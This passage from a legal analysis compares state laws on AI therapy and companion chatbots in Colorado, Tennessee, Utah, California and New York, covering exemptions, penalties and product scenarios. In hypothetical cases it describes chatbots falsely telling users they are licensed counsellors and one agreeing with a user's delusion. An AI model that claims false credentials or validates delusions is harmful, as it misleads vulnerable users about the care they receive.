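The bill also defined a "mental health companion chatbot" as a product that keeps up a personal conversation resembling one with a therapist and that a reasonable person would believe can help with a mental health condition. It allowed such a chatbot to operate if it told users, at the start and every thirty minutes afterward, that it was not human and not licensed. The maker also needed a procedure for users who expressed suicidal thoughts, could not sell users' identifiable mental health data, and had to report each year how often the chatbot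 detected suicidal thinking. HB26-1195 contains none of these protections.

HB26-1139 would also have barred health insurers and the state's Medicaid programme from paying for psychotherapy that AI conducts. This ban would have kept insurers from steering patients towards software because it costs less than a therapist, a risk that remains under Maine's exemption for Medicaid products. It would not have stopped companies from selling subscriptions.

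By May, The Center Square was describing HB26-1139 as a bill about how insurers use AI to decide on coverage, without mentioning chatbots. The Denver Gazette reported that the House had passed the bill 47 to 15. Bill Sponsor (2026), a bill-tracking site, reports that the Senate passed it without amendment on 11 May.

### Wellness tools and therapeutic homework

Both parts of HB26-1195 exempt many wellness tools, including journaling, coaching, breathing exercises, mood monitoring, "therapeutic homework" and safety planning. A tool qualifies for the exemption if it does not "diagnose or treat mental health disorders" and clearly and conspicuously discloses that it is not a substitute for clinical care. A therapist who recommends an exempt tool does not have to follow the real-time rule.

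The exemption therefore permits much of what the real-time rule appears to forbid. SonderMind's chatbot, Sonder, lets clients reflect and practise coping skills between sessions. Feldman told senators that the company had worked with the sponsors since before they introduced the bill, and that together they had made sure the exemption covered "the full range of between-session support tools". The company has a commercial interest in that result. It also welcomed a change to the original ban on detecting emotions. That change has a clear safety benefit, because the ban would have stopped Sonder from identifying users in crisis and directing them to a suicide hotline. Illinois still has this problem.

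The act does not define "treat", and the word is hard to apply to homework. If a therapist asks a client with depression to keep a thought diary in a chatbot, the diary is part of the treatment. SonderMind would say that the therapist treats the depression and the chatbot only supports that treatment. A court would probably agree, at least for structured exercises, because legislators put therapeutic homework on the list. It might not agree if the chatbot chose the exercises itself and adjusted them as the client's symptoms changed.

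Colorado defines psychotherapy to include counselling to resolve relationship conflicts, but the exemption excludes only tools that diagnose or treat mental health disorders. A chatbot that coaches couples through their arguments could therefore be exempt, even though a counsellor who did the same work would be practising psychotherapy.

### What the FDA exemption leaves

The act separately exempts products for delivering "behavioral health interventions" that the FDA has authorised, approved or cleared. The exemption also covers products under "enforcement discretion", meaning the FDA has chosen not to enforce its device rules against them, usually because the risk is low. But all these products must meet the same two conditions as wellness tools. An app that the FDA has cleared to treat depression does not qualify, because it treats a mental health disorder.

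That excludes the digital therapeutics for which an exemption would matter most. The exemption still covers low-risk products, such as an app that reminds people of coping skills, and behavioural programmes for physical conditions, such as chronic pain, but many of these would qualify as wellness tools anyway. This is odd as policy, because products that have passed federal review for treating a disorder get less protection than an unreviewed meditation app.

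It may also be a mistake. Citizen Portal reports that a Senate amendment clarified that the bill does not apply to FDA-approved treatments, but the text does not have that effect. Rhode Island exempts FDA-cleared tools without this condition, and Vermont permits them when a professional prescribes or recommends them.

The act does not forbid companies from selling a cleared depression app in Colorado. However, a label that accurately says the app delivers cognitive behavioural therapy for depression could count as representing that the app provides psychotherapy. The company would argue that software has no "professional relationship" with its users. Therapists face a firmer limit, since they may not have a client use the app between sessions if it uses AI for therapeutic communication.

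### One app under different labels

Suppose a company makes a chatbot that talks users through breathing exercises and helps them keep a diary of anxious thoughts. The company advertises the app as "calm for stressful days" and states on the opening screen that it is no substitute for clinical care. The app is exempt, so the company may sell it to anyone in Colorado, and a therapist may suggest it to a client.

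A year later the company changes the marketing but not the software. It now advertises the app as "your AI therapist" and says it is as good as a licensed counsellor and just as confidential. Each of those three claims breaks a different rule, and the company could owe up to $20,000 per violation. Users are no less safe than before, but they have more reason to trust the app with a serious illness or to put off seeing a therapist, which is the harm a rule on claims can prevent.

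The company's one remaining argument is that none of the rules on claims apply to it if the notice stays on the opening screen. The exemption depends on what a tool does and whether it carries the disclosure, and the app still offers only breathing exercises and a diary. A court would probably reject this argument, because a notice that contradicts the product's name is hardly a clear disclosure, and because the argument would let almost any wellness app call itself a therapist. The legislature could have prevented the problem by excluding products that claim to provide therapy, as Illinois does in its self-help exemption.

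The company could also avoid the word "therapist" and advertise the app as a treatment for panic disorder. It would then lose the exemption, and a therapist could no longer give the app to a client for use between sessions. The company itself would break the law only if "treatment for panic disorder" amounts to a claim to provide psychotherapy, which is doubtful under the narrow definition. The text that the House passed in April would probably have barred the company from offering this version at all.

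## Tennessee: a ban on presenting AI as a mental health professional

Tennessee's law, Senate Bill 1580 (now Public Chapter 647), contains only one prohibition. Anyone who develops or deploys an AI system "shall not advertise or represent to the public" that the system "is or is able to act as a qualified mental health professional". The law is less than a page long (LexBlog, 2026). Governor Bill Lee signed it on 1 April 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. Colorado also limits companies' claims, but it has rules for therapists as well, which Tennessee's law lacks.

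The law applies to all developers and deployers, whatever their product is for, although Sutton, in *Tennessee joins states regulating use of AI in mental health*, describes it as a rule for those who work with AI "in the mental healthcare space". OpenAI would break the law by advertising ChatGPT as a psychologist, just as the maker of a therapy app would.

The law defines AI as any model or system that can do things "generally associated with human intelligence, including reasoning and learning" (quoted in Healthcare Law Insights, 2026). This definition covers any modern chatbot but may not cover a program that follows a fixed script. In that case, a company that advertised such a program as a therapist would be subject to general consumer protection law instead.

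### Who counts as a qualified professional

The term "qualified mental health professional" comes from the definitions in the state's mental health code, which Counsel Stack reproduces. It covers psychiatrists, other physicians with expertise in psychiatry, psychologists designated as health service providers, and psychological examiners. It also covers clinical social workers, master's-level social workers with two years of mental health experience, marital and family therapists, psychiatric nurses with a master's degree, and professional counsellors. Each must hold a Tennessee licence if their profession requires one. People who treat children also qualify if they have one of these educational credentials and mental health experience with children.

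This list restricts what a company may claim about its software, while the lists in Illinois and Maine determine who may offer therapy. Life coaches, clergy and peer supporters are not on the list, so a company may call its chatbot an "AI life coach". The word "therapist" on its own is not on the list either, but that omission would help a company little, because Tennessee courts judge deception by what is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and most consumers would take "AI therapist" as a claim to a therapist's qualifications.

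| What the company says or does | Does it break the law? |
|---|---|
| Advertises "your AI psychologist" | Yes |
| Says its chatbot can do a licensed counsellor's job | Yes |
| Says its chatbot treats panic disorder | Uncertain |
| Advertises an "AI life coach" | Probably not |
| Offers therapeutic advice and says clearly that the chatbot is not a therapist | No |
| Supplies a chatbot that a psychologist gives to clients, without claiming that it is a professional | No |

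The claim to treat panic disorder is the hardest case. The attorney general could argue that treating a mental disorder is a professional's work, so claiming to do it amounts to claiming that the chatbot can act as a professional. The company would reply that the law covers claims about being a professional, not claims about results, and that self-help books also promise to relieve panic. The Missouri clause that failed in 2026 would have settled the question, because it also banned claims that AI can provide therapy or a diagnosis. Tennessee's law lacks that wording, which helps the company.

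### What the law leaves alone

Under Tennessee's law, a chatbot can take a depressed user through twelve weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy if it opens every conversation with "I am not a therapist" and its marketing is equally clear about this. The same product would probably break Illinois's ban on offering therapy, and it would break Nevada's rule on AI that a company has specifically programmed to provide care.

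Tennessee's therapists also have more freedom than those in the other six states. The law does not require them to tell clients that they use AI, get consent before software transcribes a session, or review a treatment plan that AI has drafted. Their ordinary professional duties still apply. But clinics must be careful with their advertising, because one that offers clients "our AI counsellor" is deploying an AI system and representing it as a professional.

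An older Tennessee statute might apply to the service itself. Under the text that FindLaw (2024) publishes, treating a mental health disorder without the required licence is illegal, and a client can sue an unlicensed person who "knowingly offered psychotherapy services" for damages, including the fees paid, and legal costs. But the statute doesn't mention software. Its badly drafted definition of psychotherapy also covers only interventions "by a licensed mental health professional", so read literally, an unlicensed person can never provide it. A court would probably reject that reading because it would make the statute pointless, but it would still have to decide whether a company treats a disorder when its program talks to a user. The provider of a free chatbot might also claim the exemption for peer counselling with no per-session charge.

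### When the chatbot itself claims a licence

If a man in Memphis asks a character on a companion app whether it is qualified to help him and it replies, "I am a licensed counsellor," that is exactly the kind of false claim the law targets. But the law forbids the developer or deployer to make such claims, and it does not specify whether a chatbot's reply counts as the company's own representation.

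If the company wrote instructions telling the character to claim a licence, the company has surely made the claim. The case is harder if another user created the character and named it "Licensed Counsellor Amy". The company would say that the user made the claim. The state could answer that the company runs the AI, displays the name and offers the character to everyone who opens the app. The hardest case is when the model generates the claim with nothing in its instructions to prompt it.

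Tennessee's prohibition has neither Nevada's "knowingly" nor Colorado's reference to a chatbot's outputs. Two official descriptions suggest a broad reading that covers a chatbot's claims about itself. The summary of the bill as introduced, reproduced in FastDemocracy's *SB 1580*, describes a ban on developing or deploying an AI system "that advertises or represents" itself as a professional. TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026), from the Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, a state research body, likewise says the law prohibits a chatbot "from presenting itself to the public" in this way. A court would give more weight to the enacted text, which prohibits the developer or deployer from making the representation.

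The company could also argue that a reply to one man in a private chat is not a representation "to the public". That argument is weak if the app gives the same answer to anyone who asks. A court would probably hold a company liable for a claim that its chatbot makes regularly, especially after users have complained, but might excuse a claim made only once. Until a court rules, companies would be wise to test their chatbots by asking whether they have credentials.

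### The penalty and the right to sue

A violation counts as an unfair or deceptive practice under the Tennessee Consumer Protection Act, so the attorney general does not have to prove separately that the claim misled anyone. The civil penalty is $5,000 per violation, five times the act's usual $1,000. According to Kelley Drye's *State AGs and Consumer Protection*, the attorney general's office can define a violation in many ways, so one advertisement might count as a single violation or as one for every customer it reached. The office can also seek an injunction, customer refunds and the profits the company made from the deception. It must normally give ten days' notice before suing, during which the two sides may settle.

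The new law may lower the maximum penalty for passing off a chatbot as a therapist to an older person. Under the consumer protection act, penalties can already reach $10,000 per violation when the consumer is 60 or older, according to the State of Tennessee's *Consumer Laws*. The summary in LegiList's *SB 1580* says the new law sets its $5,000 penalty "notwithstanding" the act's own limits. If the new figure replaces all of those limits, a company that deceives a 70-year-old in this way faces half the maximum that would apply to other deceptions. Legislators are very unlikely to have wanted that, and the attorney general could argue that they meant only to raise the ordinary penalty.

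LexBlog considered the private right of action the main reason such a short law could have significant consequences. But to use it, a person must have suffered "an ascertainable loss of money or property" because of a practice on the act's list, according to the statute in Counsel Stack's *Private right of action* (2026). That list already includes false claims about the approval or characteristics of a service, so most claims that a chatbot is a licensed therapist should qualify. It is harder to show that the claim caused a loss of money or property.

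If a woman paid $20 a month for six months for an "AI counsellor" that the company falsely described as licensed, she would have lost $120. A court may triple that to $360 if the company acted wilfully or knowingly (Paine, 2014). If she had used a free app and become more depressed, she might have no claim under the act, although money she later spent on a human therapist might count as a loss. The statute lets people sue "individually", which suggests that thousands of subscribers could not combine small claims in a class action. They must sue within one year of discovering the deception and within five years of when it happened, according to a guide by the State of Tennessee. Enforcement by the attorney general therefore matters more to most users than their own right to sue.

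### How the bill passed, and the broader bills that did not

Senator Page Walley, a Republican, sponsored the bill with two other Republicans and a Democrat. According to Citizen Portal's AI-generated summary, *Senate committee advances bill banning AI from advertising as a human therapist* (2026), he told the committee on 4 February 2026 that concerns from the Tennessee Association of Mental Health Organizations and from professionals had prompted the bill. He also said that state law already required anyone who provides therapy to be a licensed human. If he is right, the state only needed a new rule against presenting AI as a mental health professional, but gaps in the older statute make it doubtful that the existing requirement covers software.

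Some committee members worried that the bill might ban AI development or tools that help clinicians. The sponsor and his supporters answered that it covered honest communication to consumers, not research or assistive tools. The enacted wording supports that reading. One member added that a psychologist may use AI to help evaluate a patient but not "to substitute for a human", though the law contains no such rule.

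The House sponsor, Tim Hicks, also said at a legislative preview in January that any mental health counselling "has to come from a human", but his bill did not require that. Electric 94.9 reported his remarks in *New TN bill would prevent A.I. from being used for therapy*.

The committee approved the measure 9 to 0, the Senate passed it 32 to 0 on 9 February, and the House passed it 94 to 0 on 16 March, according to PRIA's *Tennessee SB 1580*. Both chambers handled it on their consent calendars, where bills usually pass with little or no debate.

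A far harsher bill, Senator Becky Massey's SB 1493, was before the same legislature. It would have made knowingly training AI to do any of eight things a Class A felony, which in Tennessee carries 15 to 60 years in prison. The eight included encouraging suicide, acting as a companion, acting as a licensed mental health professional, and providing emotional support "including through open-ended conversations with a user". Under the original text, summarised in LegiList's *SB 1493*, an injured person could have claimed $150,000 without proving the amount of the harm, plus punitive damages. A court could have shut the AI down until the company retrained it.

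National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) rightly objected that the bill would turn routine features of almost every major chatbot into crimes. Read literally, the bill treated a developer who trained a chatbot to comfort a grieving widow as severely as one who trained it to encourage suicide. It could also have deterred companies from training chatbots to respond kindly to suicidal users before directing them to a crisis line.

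On 23 April legislators replaced the bill's whole text with an order for a study. The Senate first wanted a new advisory council to do the study, but the House assigned it to the Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (TACIR), and the Senate agreed by 26 to 4. The report is due by 31 January 2027.

Two other chatbot bills also failed in their original form. One would have kept companies from offering minors chatbots that could encourage users to harm themselves or others, or manipulate them into doing so. It became a second TACIR study, on how the state might regulate AI. The other, HB 1898, would have required AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the attorney general. StateScoop reported that the plans had to address emotional distress for tools that minors use. The House passed the bill 94 to 0 on 16 April, but it died after the Senate sent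 it back to committee. Of the four bills, only SB 1580 became law as a rule for companies.

### The case for a narrow rule, and what it misses

Tennessee's law is easy to comply with. A company has to check how its chatbot is described in its advertising, on its app store page and in the chatbot's own replies. It doesn't have to work out whether a sleep app "improves" mental health, as in Illinois, or whether choosing a breathing exercise is a "therapeutic decision", as in Vermont. Researchers can still run trials, and people who cannot find a therapist can still get help from software. Enforcement is also simple because the main evidence is often a screenshot.

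The deception is also harmful in itself. People who believe they are talking to a licensed counsellor may follow bad advice they would otherwise question, and may assume that the law keeps what they say confidential. An honest description lets them judge the product for what it is. A ban on offering therapy corrects the same misunderstanding, but it also takes the product away from people who understood what it was.

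Bad advice can do harm even when a chatbot doesn't claim to be a therapist. TACIR's plan for its first study lists inaccurate or dangerous information, worsening delusions, emotional dependency and encouragement of self-harm, all of which can occur without a false credential. If a chatbot says it is not a therapist and then agrees with a man who believes his neighbours are poisoning him, its maker has complied with SB 1580. The law gives the company no reason to improve the chatbot's reply, only its disclaimer.

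Supporters of a narrow rule can answer that other laws deal with dangerous conversations. Families can sue for negligence, and eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over harmful conversations and other complaints (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). But such cases usually begin after someone has been hurt, and they do not establish in advance what a company's chatbot must do when a user mentions suicide.

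This is a good reason to add safety rules, but not to drop the ban on false claims. Tennessee could require a procedure for users in crisis without deciding who may provide therapy. SB 1493 shows how badly an overly broad rule about conversations can go wrong. Legislators may not act soon, since TACIR will start its second study, on how to regulate chatbots, only after it finishes the first.

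## Utah, California and New York: rules without a ban

Utah, California and New York let companies offer chatbots to people in distress but regulate how they do it. Utah's rules are specific to mental health chatbots, while the main rules in California and New York cover companion chatbots. In August 2026 the California Legislature passed a therapy bill that began as a copy of the Illinois act, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

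### Utah: permission with conditions

Utah's HB 452 took effect on 7 May 2025, before any of the seven therapy laws. It covers chatbots that use generative AI to hold conversations like the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist. It applies only if the company represents that the chatbot can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. The law excludes programs that only play scripted exercises, such as guided meditations, or only match people with a human therapist.

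ChatGPT is probably outside the definition because OpenAI sells it for general use. But the test of what a reasonable person would believe leaves some room for argument, since many people believe ChatGPT helps them with anxiety.

A company must disclose clearly that its mental health chatbot is AI and not a human being:

- before a user first gets access to it;
- at the start of a conversation, if the user has been away for more than seven days;
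- whenever a user asks whether AI is involved.

Someone who talks to the chatbot every evening may therefore see the notice once and never again.

The privacy rules are stricter and bar the company from selling or sharing users' identifiable health information or the messages they type. The rules make exceptions for a health care provider who requests the information with the user's consent, for the user's health plan at the user's request, and for contractors who help run the chatbot under privacy safeguards.

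The company also may not use a person's messages to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to promote or how to present it, unless the advertisement is for the chatbot itself. If a man writes that he can't sleep, the app may not use that message to advertise sleeping pills to him. It could show the same advertisement to every user if it labelled it as advertising and disclosed any sponsor. Utah's Division of Consumer Protection can fine the company up to $2,500 per violation.

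None of these rules requires the chatbot to give good advice. To encourage good advice, legislators offered companies a legal defence if they write a safety policy, file it with the state and follow it. The policy must explain how licensed therapists help develop and review the chatbot, how the company tests it before release and regularly afterwards, and what happens when a user is at immediate risk of physical harm. It must also give users a way to report harmful conversations and put users' safety ahead of engagement and profit. The company must keep records of the underlying AI models, the training data and how it handles users' data.

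If the state accused a company of practising therapy without a licence under the older licensing law, the company could defend itself by showing that it had filed a proper policy and was complying with it at the time. Legislators put this defence in the statute on mental health professions, so it seems to cover such charges but not a claim that the company sold users' data. Filing is voluntary, and a company that files nothing may still offer its chatbot, but without the defence.

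Utah chose this approach after its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which legislators had created in 2024, took mental health as its first subject and consulted therapists and companies. The reasoning is that people who cannot get a therapist will use chatbots anyway, so the state should reward careful development rather than drive careful companies away. Uncertainty about licensing law deters cautious companies more than reckless ones, whereas the defence favours the cautious ones.

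One weakness of this approach is that the company writes its own policy and the state does not test the chatbot before people use it. The company must have procedures to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist would. That standard is very demanding on paper, but it seems hard to measure, and a dispute over it would probably arise only after someone had been hurt. Still, Utah gives companies a reason to improve what their chatbots tell a suicidal user, whereas Tennessee's law gives them a reason to improve only the disclaimer.

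### California's SB 903 and how it narrowed

Senator Steve Padilla, a Democrat from San Diego, introduced SB 903 on 21 January 2026 and gave it the same title as the Illinois act. The first version would have barred anyone from offering or advertising therapy in California unless a licensed professional was responsible for the care. The state's Department of Consumer Affairs could have imposed penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to his office in *Senator Padilla Introduces Protections from Dangerous AI Therapy Products*.

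Amendments in April removed those penalties and gave enforcement to the licensing boards. The bill still banned offering therapy when the first committee considered it, according to the Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development's *SB 903* (2026). The June version dropped that ban and prohibited only advertising or "purporting to offer" psychotherapy through companion chatbots, according to the official digests collected in CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026).

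That change left a gap. The bill defined the "use" of AI as administrative and supplementary support and then restricted that use. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out in *SB 903* (2026) that this implied a company could hand psychotherapy over entirely to AI without any restriction. In July legislators therefore added a rule that anyone who "provides or facilitates psychotherapy services" may use AI only for administrative and supplementary support, with some listed exceptions.

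The new rule may have brought back much of the original ban. A company whose app treats depression arguably provides psychotherapy services, and its AI does far more than support a professional. The company could have replied that the bill covered chatbots in a separate clause, which restricted only claims and offers. The committee's reason for the amendment supports the broader reading, but restoring the original sentence would have settled the point.

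The sponsors didn't always keep up with these changes. The Assembly committee's July analysis quotes the psychologists' and family therapists' associations as writing that the bill barred anyone from providing psychotherapy unless a licensed professional conducted it, but legislators had removed that clause a month earlier. Supporters of Colorado's bill made a similar mistake.

### What the final bill required of clinics

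Most of the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) reproduces, concerned clinics and the people who work in them. They would have needed a licensed professional's review and approval to let AI make therapeutic decisions, generate diagnoses or treatment plans, detect emotions, or decide how urgently somebody needed care. California's rule was looser than that of Illinois, which forbids therapists to use AI to detect emotions even if they review the result.

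The bill would have barred AI from conducting therapeutic conversations with patients without the same review, unless the product complied with federal health privacy law and the FDA had approved or cleared it for that use. Like Vermont's law, the bill did not specify whether a professional could approve a chatbot's conversations in advance or had to check each one.

The screening rule was the most contested. Many clinics ask patients to fill in a standard depression questionnaire before a first appointment. SB 903 would have let software present the questions, add up the score and send it to a psychologist. But the software could not have told a patient that her score suggested moderate depression, or moved her up the waiting list, until a professional had approved it. The bill would still have allowed AI to suggest that a person who described serious problems talk to a licensed professional.

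Clinics would also have needed a patient's consent before using AI to record or transcribe a session. Patients could have consented aloud, as long as someone documented it, and those who refused would still have had a right to care.

Therapists often have no choice about the software their employer buys, a problem that SB 903 addressed and the Illinois act does not. If a hospital required its psychologists to use a tool that broke the rules, the hospital would have been responsible for deploying it lawfully. A board could not have disciplined a psychologist for a violation caused solely by a feature outside the psychologist's control. This is fairer than making the therapist answer for everything, and it probably helps explain why a health workers' union co-sponsored the bill.

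Academic and nonprofit institutions could have continued their research under the usual ethics and privacy rules, without a hospital partner. A company running a trial alone would not have qualified. The bill also exempted religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that did not claim to offer psychotherapy.

### Supporters and opponents

The bill's co-sponsors were the National Union of Healthcare Workers, the California Behavioral Health Association, and the state's associations for psychologists and for marriage and family therapists. Mental Health America of California, the state parent-teacher association and Oakland Privacy also supported it. The co-sponsors argued that AI lacks clinical judgement and accountability, and they named products advertised as AI therapists, including TherapistGPT and "Abby-Your AI Therapist".

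By July the opponents included the California Hospital Association, the California Medical Association, the state Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the telehealth companies Teladoc Health and TimelyCare. All had registered as "oppose unless amended" rather than opposing the bill outright.

The hospitals and doctors argued that California already prohibits AI from delivering psychotherapy, because its licensing laws reserve that work for licensed people. The Medical Board of California (2026) gave this view some support in August, when it told its members that only a licensed natural person may practise medicine in the state. Treating a mental condition without the required licence can bring a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in a county jail. But a clearer rule would still have had some use, because companies were selling "AI therapists" in California while those laws were in force, and it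 is unclear there, as in other states, whether the licensing laws cover software.

Teladoc mainly objected that clinics had used automated intake systems for years. It also saw a conflict between SB 903 and SB 243, Padilla's own law on companion chatbots. SB 243 requires companies to respond to users who express suicidal thoughts, which means detecting a mental state, but the April version of SB 903 forbade detecting mental states at all. The two did conflict for a product that was both a companion chatbot and part of a patient's therapy. Later amendments reduced the conflict by allowing detection with a professional's approval, but a response to a suicidal user cannot wait for that approval.

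TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce objected to a ban on training AI with data from psychotherapy, and they largely won. The final text forbade companies to share, sell, store or train on such data only if they did so "in a manner inconsistent with any applicable law", so it prohibited little beyond what was already illegal.

In April, the Medical Board asked for any reports or studies on how the Illinois law had affected people there, according to the Senate committee's analysis. The rule that legislators were about to copy had been in force for eight months, and the board doubted that enough time had passed to judge its effects.

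### The veto and AB 1979

Industry opposition had little effect on the votes. The Senate passed SB 903 by 39 to 0 in May. The Assembly passed it 74 to 1 on 30 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 40 to 0 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Senator Steve Padilla's office gave the Assembly vote as 71 to 4 in its announcement, *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*.

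Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September. Azra Bihorac's essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) paraphrases his message. In her account, he objected to the breadth of the restrictions, including the requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening determinations. He also invited legislators to keep looking for ways to preserve professional judgement without all of the bill's requirements.

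Both reasons concern the rules for clinics. Bihorac mentions no objection from the governor to the clause on companion chatbots, so a bill with only that clause might have survived, although his silence does not prove it. The governor had made a similar argument a year earlier when he vetoed AB 1064, a bill on children's use of chatbots, writing that its restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors.

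Legislators could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The bill had passed by far more than that, but overrides are rare, and none is known in this case. The two-year session ended in November, so Padilla or another legislator would have to introduce a new bill. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor may disagree with the veto.

In the same session Newsom signed AB 1979, which covers some of the same ground for health care in general. According to Nonalgorithmic, it does three things:

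- Health facilities must take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when software informs a decision about care.
- AI may not independently perform functions that the law reserves for licensed professionals.
- Health care chatbots come under California's medical confidentiality law.

The rule on reserved functions could be important for AI therapy. Psychotherapy is licensed work, so a hospital that let a chatbot treat patients on its own would have difficulty defending itself. It is less clear whether the rule covers a company that sells an app directly to the public, because the company would deny that its software performs a licensed function. The older licensing laws leave the same dispute open.

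Newsom also vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians from employer retaliation for overriding an AI recommendation. California psychologists still have the authority to disagree with the software.

California's AB 489, a 2025 law, already prohibits AI companies from using protected professional titles or implying that a licensed human is providing the care, both in advertising and in how the product works. A chatbot that tells a user "I am a licensed psychologist" breaks that law. An app that calls itself an "AI therapist" is a harder case because the company can argue that the name makes clear that no human is involved. SB 903 would have settled the question for companion chatbots by prohibiting any claim that they are therapists or provide therapy.

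### Companion chatbot laws in California and New York

Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Because the definition depends on what the system can do and not on how the company sells it, it may cover a therapy app that remembers its users, and arguably ChatGPT. Customer service bots are exempt.

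The company must disclose that its chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. The company must also have a procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Each year it must report how many crisis referrals it made to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from the reports, according to National Law Review. These figures could eventually show how often people in crisis turn to chatbots, which the therapy laws don't require anyone to track.

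People who suffer an injury because a company broke SB 243 can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A user of a free app therefore does not have to show that she lost money, a requirement that is a serious obstacle under Tennessee's law.

When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell them that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, adds independent child safety audits. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, as can a parent on the child's behalf, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

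New York's first companion chatbot law has been in force since 5 November 2025. It covers AI systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. Companies must tell every user, adult or child, that they are not talking to a human. They must do so at the start of a conversation, though they need not do this more than once a day, and again at least every three hours if the conversation continues. They must also have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users have no express right to sue.

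On 28 October 2026 New York added a law against "unsafe" behaviour by companion chatbots with children. It covers only minors, so adults in distress still depend on the 2025 law.

### What a distressed adult gets under each approach

The table uses the example of a 40-year-old man with depression who cannot find a therapist and opens an app at two in the morning. It compares his position in the three states with his position under the Illinois therapy act.

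| | Utah | California | New York | Illinois therapy act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May a company offer him an AI therapy app? | Yes, with conditions | No specific ban, but licensing law may apply | No specific ban, but licensing law may apply | Only if a licensed professional conducts the therapy |
| Notice that he is talking to AI | Before first use, after a week away, and when he asks | If he could reasonably mistake it for a human | At the start and every three hours | No rule for companies |
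| Referral to a crisis service | No direct duty, but the company needs a safety procedure for the legal defence | Required for companion chatbots | Required for companion chatbots | No rule |
| Privacy of what he types | No sale, and no advertising based on it | Medical confidentiality for health care chatbots | No rule in the companion law | Covers therapists' records and communications |

Utah's law gives chatbot makers a reason to involve therapists in design, and it protects users' messages from advertisers. California and New York do more for a user who becomes suicidal, because they require any app that counts as a companion chatbot to have a crisis procedure. A company without one is breaking the law in those states, whereas a company in Utah can skip the safety policy and accept the legal risk. Whether crisis procedures work well in practice is a separate question.

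In Illinois, a company that obeys the law will not offer him the app. That protects him from a badly designed product and from mistakenly believing he is receiving treatment, but it does not get him an appointment. If he opens a general-purpose chatbot instead, the Illinois act probably does not protect him, since it has no rules on disclosure, crisis referral or advertising for the companies that run such chatbots. He may then have less protection than he would have had in Utah using an app built for depression.

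A ban on AI therapy looks better if a user would otherwise have put off seeing an available therapist. A pleasant, cheap app that is open at all hours can make it easier to postpone treatment, and the notices required in Utah, California and New York would not necessarily prevent that. A ban removes the temptation, at least for apps that companies sell as treatment.

States can combine a ban with other rules. Rhode Island bans companies from offering AI therapy and will also regulate companion chatbots from January 2027. Residents who turn to a companion app because no therapy app is available should then have some protection there too. California could keep its crisis rules and add a short ban on calling a chatbot a therapist, without adopting the clinical screening rules that Newsom rejected.

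## How the laws apply to actual products, and how they are enforced

The seven laws often give different answers about the same product, and some statutes give no clear answer. Five cases show where they differ:

- A user asks a general-purpose chatbot for help with panic attacks. Its maker does not promote it for mental health.
- A companion app offers a character named "Therapist", which comforts users and teaches them coping techniques.
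- A wellness app uses AI to guide people through breathing exercises and a mood diary. The company sells it for everyday stress and states clearly that it is no substitute for clinical care.
- A doctor prescribes an app that the FDA has authorised as a treatment for depression.
- A therapist records a session and has AI write the notes.

In the table, "unclear" means that the statute supports either answer. "Probably" means that one reading is better but a court could reject it.

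| | General-purpose chatbot | "Therapist" character | Wellness app | FDA-authorised app | AI session notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Probably allowed | Probably forbidden | Unclear | Forbidden if AI conducts the treatment | Allowed if the therapist checks them |
| Illinois | Probably allowed | Probably forbidden | Probably allowed | Probably forbidden | Allowed with written consent |
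| Tennessee | Allowed | Probably forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Maine | Probably allowed | Probably forbidden | Unclear | Probably allowed | Allowed with consent |
| Colorado | Allowed | Probably forbidden | Allowed | Allowed, with limits on claims | Allowed with written consent and review |
| Vermont | Probably allowed | Unclear | Unclear | Probably allowed | Allowed if the software meets federal privacy law |
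| Rhode Island | Probably allowed | Probably forbidden, but with no fine | Probably allowed | Allowed if the FDA "cleared" it | Allowed with notice; consent unclear |

### Help with panic attacks from a general-purpose chatbot

The maker of a general-purpose chatbot is fairly safe as long as it offers the chatbot for any use. If the company adds a button to the opening screen labelled "Talk through your anxiety", Illinois could reasonably call that offering therapy, because the company now offers help with a mental health problem, even though the model and its replies haven't changed. The button would still be lawful in Tennessee and Colorado, provided the company did not present the chatbot as a professional or its replies as psychotherapy.

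Some general-purpose chatbots also host products that other people make. Jared Moore, a Stanford University researcher quoted in the Daily Herald's *Illinois bans AI therapy as some states begin to scrutinize chatbots*, objected that people could find a "licensed" therapy bot in the store for customised versions of ChatGPT. Because somebody gave that bot its name and instructions, OpenAI could not defend it by pointing out that ordinary ChatGPT answers questions on any subject. The bot is therefore closer to the companion character.

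### A character named "Therapist"

A character named "Therapist" is at risk even in Tennessee, because the name itself claims that the character is a therapist. The company's best defence is that users know the character is fictional, as they would with one named "Pirate". But unlike the pirate, "Therapist" may well do the job it is named for. If a user describes panic attacks, it asks when they began and suggests an exercise.

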